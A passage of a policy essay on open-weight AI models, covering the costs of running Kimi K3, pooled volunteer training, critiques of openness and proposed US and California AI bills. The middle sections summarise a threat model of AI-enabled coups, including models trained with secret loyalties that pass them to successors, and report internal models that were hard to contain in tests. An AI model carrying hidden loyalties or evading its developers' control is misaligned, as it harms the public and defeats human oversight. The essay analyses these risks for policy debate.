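Buyers also have to pay for servers, networking, cooling and electricity. 快刀青衣 estimates that 64 chips draw 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home's wiring can supply. Chips are not always available to rent either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that clusters were very hard to find in spring 2026.

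A single person who rented the hardware would also waste most of it. Hyperstack's 32 chips produced 5.8 tokens, or about four words, a second for one user. At $64 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $3,100, while Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens of output. Hyperstack was using older chips joined by ordinary Ethernet. vLLM reached 370 tokens a second on 16 newer chips, but even those would cost well over $100 per million tokens with only one user. Commercial hosts can charge much less because they serve many people at once.

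A medium-sized organisation is much better placed than an individual to run K3. If 1,000 people share two machines with eight B300s each, the rent comes to about $127 a month per person. A university, a newspaper group or a trade union might find that worth paying for a model that no outside company can monitor or change, though it would also need some engineers. Publishing K3's weights therefore gave new independence to thousands of organisations, but to very few individuals.

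### What fits on one computer

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion weights, also stored mostly at four bits, and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI says it performs about as well on common tests as o3-mini, a closed model from January 2025. Without an internet connection, it can translate a letter, summarise a report, or write and explain a short program, and it may be good enough for a dissident drafting a leaflet.

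K3 can work on a large software project for hours, use other programs, and take in about a million tokens of text at once. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks done through typed commands, Moonshot reports that K3 scored 88.3, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So someone who runs a model on a laptop gets privacy, but the model is far less capable than frontier models.

People have tried to close this gap by compressing large models further. Vast.ai, which rents out chips, offers copies of K3 cut to one or two bits per weight that run on one server. Even at one bit, 2.8 trillion weights take 350 gigabytes, over twenty times the memory of that laptop, and heavy compression usually makes answers worse. 爱范儿, another Chinese technology site, calculated that holding the full K3 would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes each, and doubted that the machines could exchange data fast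 enough to be usable. It added that most people who ran "DeepSeek" at home in 2025 were running much smaller models released alongside the full one. Moonshot has published no small versions of K3.

Individuals can adapt small models as well as run them. Someone with a good graphics card can fine-tune a model of gpt-oss-20b's size on their own documents, usually by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. This is probably the most power that open weights give to one person, though it still depends on somebody else having trained the original model.

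### Pooling computers over the internet

Some developers hope that volunteers could train models together without a large company. The obstacle is sending data between their computers. In a data centre, thousands of chips each process a different batch of text, then combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, each set of corrections is about 20 gigabytes and would take many minutes to send over an ordinary internet connection.

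In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own full copy of the model for a hundred steps or more, then sends only the total change in the weights. The sites average their changes, apply the result to the shared model and start again. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method and also compressed the changes, which together reduced the traffic about 400-fold.

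Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, finished in November 2024, was the first well-known model of this kind with 10 billion weights. Thirty contributors on three continents supplied up to 112 H100s for 42 days. At October's rental price, that computing would cost at most $310,000. Nous Research, another start-up, built a network called Psyche for the same purpose and announced a 40-billion-weight model for it in May 2025.

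| Run | Weights | Starting point | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (November 2024) | 10 billion | From scratch | Up to 112 H100s on three continents |
| INTELLECT-2 (May 2025) | 32 billion | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Contributors around the world |
| INTELLECT-3 (November 2025) | 106 billion | Z.AI's GLM-4.5-Air | 512 H200s in one cluster |
| Hermes 4.3 (December 2025) | 36 billion | A ByteDance model | Nous's Psyche network |
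| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | From scratch | Anyone with suitable data-centre chips |

The training runs are less independent than they first appear. All three that started from an existing model started from a Chinese one, and Prime Intellect moved INTELLECT-3, its largest, into a single cluster for about two months.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that volunteers can train open models, because its organisers trained it from scratch and let contributors join or leave without approval. It was the largest run of its kind at the time. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens took some 5 × 10^23 operations. That is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1, but only 1/200 of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26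 for Grok 4 in 2025, a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B. At H100 rental prices, Covenant-72B's training would cost about $1 million and Grok 4's nearly $1 billion. Frontier companies have bought many more chips since.

By a rough calculation, about 900,000 home computers with high-end gaming cards, running perfectly for 100 days, could perform as many operations as were used to train Grok 4. That number is conceivable, since Hugging Face has 18 million users. But the usual method requires a full copy of the model at every site, and no gaming card could hold a model that large. For this reason, most contributors so far have owned or rented data-centre servers. Pooled training lets small companies and enthusiasts with money act together, which has some value for people who fear monopoly, but it does not yet let the public build a frontier model.

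Volunteers would also need training data, and they would get little help from K3's release. NVIDIA's page on the model lists the size, sources and labelling of its training data as undisclosed.

### Why critics think openness leaves power where it was

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this criticism in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They accept that open models can be more transparent and that other people can reuse and extend them. But building and running a large model also takes chips, data, paid labour and development software, and a few companies control most of these. Meta and Google, for example, created the two main software frameworks for building models. When outsiders build on a company's free model or tools, their work tends to fit that company's products. The three also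 warn that companies use the language of openness to argue for exemptions from regulation.

张 (2026) argues in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* that the release of Kimi K3 mainly benefited companies that sell computing. 快刀青衣 compares it to a famous restaurant publishing a free recipe that requires 64 professional stoves. Nvidia makes most of the chips needed to run open models like K3, and has agreed to buy the site that distributes them.

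K3 does not depend entirely on Nvidia, though. vLLM can run the model on AMD chips, and 张 reports that Huawei's chips supported it on the day of release. 吕 (2026) notes in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that Moonshot tested K3 on chips from Nvidia and other suppliers.

A harder problem for libertarians is that the supply of new open models depends on a few firms and the states that govern them. Meta became wary of open release in 2025, and Beijing could order Chinese laboratories to stop publishing. Moonshot is still publishing so far, and vLLM already supports a successor called K3.1 Pro. If all developers stopped releasing open models now, existing copies would keep working but slowly become obsolete. Open models are four to seven months behind the best closed models today, so in a year the best open model would be 16 to 19 months behind.

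Widder and colleagues show that open weights are not enough to end the concentration of power, but not that the concentration would be just as bad without them. People who use open models may still have to rent computing power, but if they can choose among several providers, they are much less likely to lose access than people who depend on a single company.

### Many hosts instead of one

Supporters of open weights can point out that customers have a choice of hosts. 张 lists Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean among the companies ready to serve K3 when Moonshot published it, and Google Cloud and CoreWeave also support it. If one host raises its prices, closes an account or goes bankrupt, a customer can move to another and keep the same model. Claude Fable 5's customers did not have that option in June. A single government would also struggle to shut down every host,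 because Nebius is based in Amsterdam and Huawei in China.

K3 is also cheaper to use, at about a third of the price of closed models of similar ability according to 快刀青衣, who thinks a small business would spend between a few thousand and tens of thousands of yuan a month. Ferreira (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3, firing a shot across the bow*, reports savings of up to tenfold when a request repeats earlier text. However, Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that prices for AI tokens and for chip rental moved in opposite directions during the year, so lower token prices do not always come from cheaper chips.

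The licence limits this competition. Moonshot AI lets anyone use and modify K3 for free, but a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Small hosts and organisations that run K3 only for themselves are exempt. Most large hosts presumably earn more than $20 million, so Moonshot could favour some of them over others, at least where courts would enforce the licence. Moonshot also gave Baseten the weights before releasing them to the public.

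Customers who use a host also give up some privacy, because the host's computers process every request. They can choose a company or country they trust, but complete privacy requires running the model on their own hardware.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Competition among hosts does not affect access to models that a laboratory keeps to itself. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models, and staff were discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

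The report relies on insiders, and outsiders cannot check how large the gap is. If the report is right, the usual figure of four to seven months understates how far the public is behind, because it compares open models only with closed models that companies have released.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained why such a gap might be dangerous in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do those people's work, a handful of leaders might manage without them. The paper describes several ways this could happen:

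- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that obey that leader, even when the orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If the model then helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group has AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and uses it before others can catch up.

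The argument strengthens Jeremy Howard's case for dispersed power because it explains how a company without an army might become a political threat. It depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace most of the people a coup needs, which no public model can do yet. The danger also differs from the one the employees described to Axios, that people might fail to control the model at all, and a remedy for one could make the other worse.

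### Release, oversight or shared access

Publishing the weights of the strongest models would end exclusive access to them. Researchers could search the weights for secret loyalties, although they might miss one that a skilled insider had hidden well. But nobody could reverse the release, and some of the people who know these models best think they are unsafe. Power would also remain very uneven, because a laboratory with 100,000 B300s could run 12,500 copies of a model of K3's size, while the organisation with 1,000 members could run one or two.

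Outside oversight can start before release. Auditors could test models for hidden loyalties and read logs of what senior staff ask them to do. Davidson and colleagues also want models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. These measures target misuse by insiders directly without putting a dangerous model on the internet. Their weakness is that the overseer may be a government, which Davidson and colleagues consider as likely a source of a coup as a company. The White House's secret review framework shows how little the public may learn about such an arrangement.

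Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing the most powerful capabilities among several independent parties, so that no group has them alone. The parties might include rival companies, the legislature, the courts and allied governments. In the toy model discussed earlier, most of the protection against tyranny came from the first few independent parties to gain access, long before the public did.

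For models too dangerous to publish, shared access combined with audits looks better than the alternatives, but its safety depends heavily on who chooses the participants. A president may choose only allies, who could then act together. A law could reserve places for the opposition party and foreign institutes, and let anyone left out complain to the courts. Libertarians would still object, rightly, that ordinary people must trust a small group. An open model a few months older than the restricted ones gives people some means of checking what that group tells them.

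## Bills to ban superintelligence or cap computing power

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want Congress to ban the building of the most powerful AI models, even if several institutions would share them. A California state senator would let officials limit the computing power that large companies use to improve their models. Other members of Congress have proposed tests and approvals. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

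### What the superintelligence ban would do

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or AI that could plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power and then do so.

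The bill would also pause work on AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B passed the bill's threshold in 2024. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Because the pause would have no fixed end date, Congress could prolong it for years by underfunding the department.

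After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), adds that the department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

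Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). Others who worry about advanced AI thought the bill went too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency, could accept a pause of several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposed a ban that was both permanent and unilateral.

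### Whether the ban covers today's models

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected in November that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The objection rests on a clause about "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the six traits it lists. These include "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and getting round restrictions to hack into computers.

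OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill. Whether Astra counts as superintelligent depends on which humans it has to outperform. It probably does better than an average adult at most written tasks, but it is less clear that it beats the best specialists in most fields. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means matching humans, not surpassing them. The sponsors' early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, so on Brockman's view it might have included Astra. The bill as introduced apparently covers only systems that outperform humans.

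The list of precursors covers Astra. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could break into a hardened company network without human help, and hacking is a listed trait. Current models also speed up AI research. Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own tool, Claude Code. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could dispute whether this "greatly" accelerates research, but a model needs only one of the listed traits to qualify.

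Reason is right that the bill would outlaw current frontier models, though through the list of precursors and probably not through the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors are fairly open about this, and said in September that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems, which may well be true, since transcription software has none of these traits. But voters who hear about a ban on superintelligence may not expect it to cover a chatbot they use at work.

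The criminal penalties cover reckless violations. A researcher who ignored an obvious risk that a model would have a listed trait could go to prison, even without intending to build a banned system.

The most important word in the bill for open models is "possess". Kimi K3 has designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture, and a prosecutor could present this as automated AI research. If a court agreed, every American with K3 on a hard drive would possess a banned system. OpenAI might be able to remove a dangerous ability from Astra under the new department's supervision, but nobody could do the same for the copies of K3 on private machines.

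### What enforcement would require

Libertarians also object that a government would have to monitor chips, research and people to enforce such a ban. Some parts of the bill would require much more monitoring than others.

The pause on large training runs would need the least monitoring. A run of 10^25 operations would take nearly 10,000 H100 chips about a month and cost some $19 million at October's rental prices. Officials could find most such runs by requiring reports from data centres and cloud companies, without inspecting anyone's home computer. But the pause would probably not have covered DeepSeek's V3, which took less computing power to train. As training became more efficient, the department would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor smaller clusters.

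Enforcing the ban on possession would be much more intrusive. K3's weights fit on one drive, so officials who wanted to find every copy would have to monitor downloads or search private computers, which comes close to the surveillance Bostrom imagined. Supporters could answer that police enforce laws against illegal weapons without searching every home, and that stopping commercial hosts would achieve most of the purpose because very few individuals can run K3. Both points are fair, but the second suggests that the bill doesn't need to punish individuals for possession.

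Research is even harder to police. If someone discovers how to train a given model with a tenth of the computing power, every threshold in the law becomes less effective. A government determined to prevent superintelligence would eventually want to keep such discoveries secret, but courts would probably treat a ban on publishing them as a prior restraint. Officials could more easily monitor chartered companies, but a new training method may come from a university or another country. Sanders and Casar propose international agreements and export controls to address the foreign part of the problem.

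Sanders had earlier proposed a cruder limit that would need hardly any surveillance, since building sites are hard to hide. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, from his Senate office in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026) replied that AI companies profit only by offering customers something worth more than its price, so a freeze would hurt customers too. A freeze would also make computing scarcer for companies that host open models, even harmless ones.

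### Whose power the sponsors fear

Sanders and Casar share the libertarian fear of concentrated power, but they see AI companies as its source. Sanders argued in his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of humanity. Casar warned that superintelligence could take Americans' freedom as well as their lives, and complained that the law regulates cutting-edge AI less than the average food truck. Both pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous to handle safely. In their view, none has done much to back up its promise.

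An effective ban on superintelligent systems would have one advantage over every kind of licensing, because nobody would gain the power over others that Jeremy Howard expected licence holders to have.

The ban could have this effect only if it also bound governments. The sponsors' summary forbids any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence but does not mention the armed forces. If the Pentagon could keep developing it, the bill would create the monopoly that libertarians fear most. The president would normally nominate the head of the new department. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States intended to stay ahead. A secretary who shared his view might write lenient rules for favoured companies and refuse charters to the rest.

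The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress, which Republicans control until January. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans would support it. Such a bill would need to define the term, which the present bill uses only once and doesn't explain, according to Reason. Programmers at AI companies already get much of their code from models, so Congress would have to say how much human involvement would keep AI development outside the ban.

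### California's limit on computing

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that it would apply to large frontier developers. Every month they would publish how they divided their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and someone independent would verify the figures. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) could then do three things:

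- limit the computing power a company spends on frontier research and development
- delay or limit the company's internal use of models that automate AI research
- require it to spend a minimum share of its computing power on reducing risks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company devotes half its computing power to research, 45% to customers and 5% to reducing risks. Cal OES could order it to double the safety share, or to hold research computing at its present level for six months. Customers could keep using the existing models in the meantime, which they could not do when the Commerce Department shut down Claude Fable 5. The power over internal use is also new. Unlike a rule about public release, it would cover the models that AI companies keep to themselves.

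Cal OES would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options before acting. Montana's Right to Compute Act has a similar requirement, but there a judge decides whether a less burdensome rule would have been enough. In California, Cal OES would decide that itself, and a company that disagreed would have to persuade a court to overturn the decision.

If SB 27 keeps SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, including the $500 million revenue threshold, it will not cover universities, small open developers, or almost anyone who runs or fine-tunes a downloaded model. The bill restricts the computing used to build models, so a large company would face the same limits whether or not it published its weights. Open developers might still look worse in the monthly reports, because other companies often host their models and research would therefore make up a large share of the developers'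 own computing.

A California cap on computing power would largely not reach Chinese developers, so it would help models such as Kimi and GLM catch up with American ones. That would alarm Dario Amodei but might please someone who wants power spread widely. American companies could also move their research to data centres in Texas, and courts would then have to decide whether California may limit research there.

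A companion bill, AB 1 or the ASSURE Act, would give California more direct control over individual models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess severe dangers before using a model internally or releasing it, and that the state would assign the evaluators. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. An order to stop training would work equally well against open and closed developers, but an order to stop using a model could not prevent people from running downloaded copies. Some large companies now want similar limits. Microsoft, which published the July letter defending open weights, has since recommended legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and government evaluation of advanced models.

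### The milder federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US federal bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers control |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet department | Superintelligence, a precursor trait, or 10^25 operations |
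| SB 27 (California) | Cal OES | Official findings about a large developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, relying on independent testers | A model that officials consider dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce, relying on independent testers | Any release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce, with its own testers inside companies | Internal use or release of a model, or capabilities growing too fast |
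| Great American AI Act (draft) | Congress, in place of the states | A state or local law that specifically regulates model development |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would interfere least, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That should appeal somewhat to Neil Chilson and other libertarians who thought an open licensing system less bad than a secret one, though they would prefer neither.

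The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Department's testing centre could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other inputs the company uses. The centre could also require a set level of human oversight, which would let it forbid fully automated AI research. This is more workable than an undefined ban on recursive self-improvement, because officials could specify which decisions a person has to make. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act would not apply for 18 months.

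The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This could revive the argument over SB 1047 for open-weight models. If a stranger downloads a model, removes its safeguards and leaves it running, and the model then breaks into a hospital's network, Congress or a court would have to decide whether it still counts as the original developer's model.

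The descriptions of these federal bills include no special route of appeal. A company that lost its approval would probably rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal judges set aside arbitrary agency decisions. That would give it more legal recourse than Anthropic had against the order it received, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from such review. But a lawsuit can outlast a model's time at the frontier, so a firm deadline and a written explanation might help a developer more than a right to sue. Under the Sanders bill, someone accused of a crime would also get a trial, where prosecutors would have to prove that the system had a forbidden trait.

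None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but the draft Great American AI Act would. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released the draft in June. For three years, it would set aside state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". If Congress passed the draft as written, it could block parts of both California bills. A company could use it as a defence when a state tried to enforce such a law, and a judge would decide whether the law was about model development. Many companies would welcome one set of rules instead of fifty, but people would have no other recourse if the federal rules were weak.

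Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to legislators, and Politico published it in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is at odds with Amodei's request that officials be able to block such models. It gives some support to David Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture, although Sacks expected Anthropic to seek heavy rules that would burden its rivals.

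Congress has been slow to act on any of this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but the full House had not voted on any of them. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Pacing the Frontier and the antitrust suit

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the US government to back work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, a more modest request than a ban. Amodei signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. According to Willison, the signatories worried that competition would push companies to automate their research faster than anyone could handle safely.

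The statement calls for the means to slow research without calling for a slowdown. That makes it easier to support, but the surveillance objection still applies. Any tool that can check whether a Chinese or American company has slowed its research must reveal something about how the company uses its chips, and a government could also use that tool for other purposes.

Companies that try to slow down together can face antitrust claims. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A secret agreement to delay better products would give customers a serious complaint, whatever the motive. But the subscribers have to prove that an agreement existed, and similar public warnings from several executives are weak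 evidence of one. American antitrust law also generally allows competitors to jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would benefit them.

The suit may therefore make private restraint riskier than lobbying for regulation. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said the work need not wait for one. A company that slows down alone could lose customers to its rivals, but it could be sued if it agrees with them to slow down together. A limit set by Congress or Cal OES would avoid both problems, but it would give officials a power over computing that libertarians don't want them to have.
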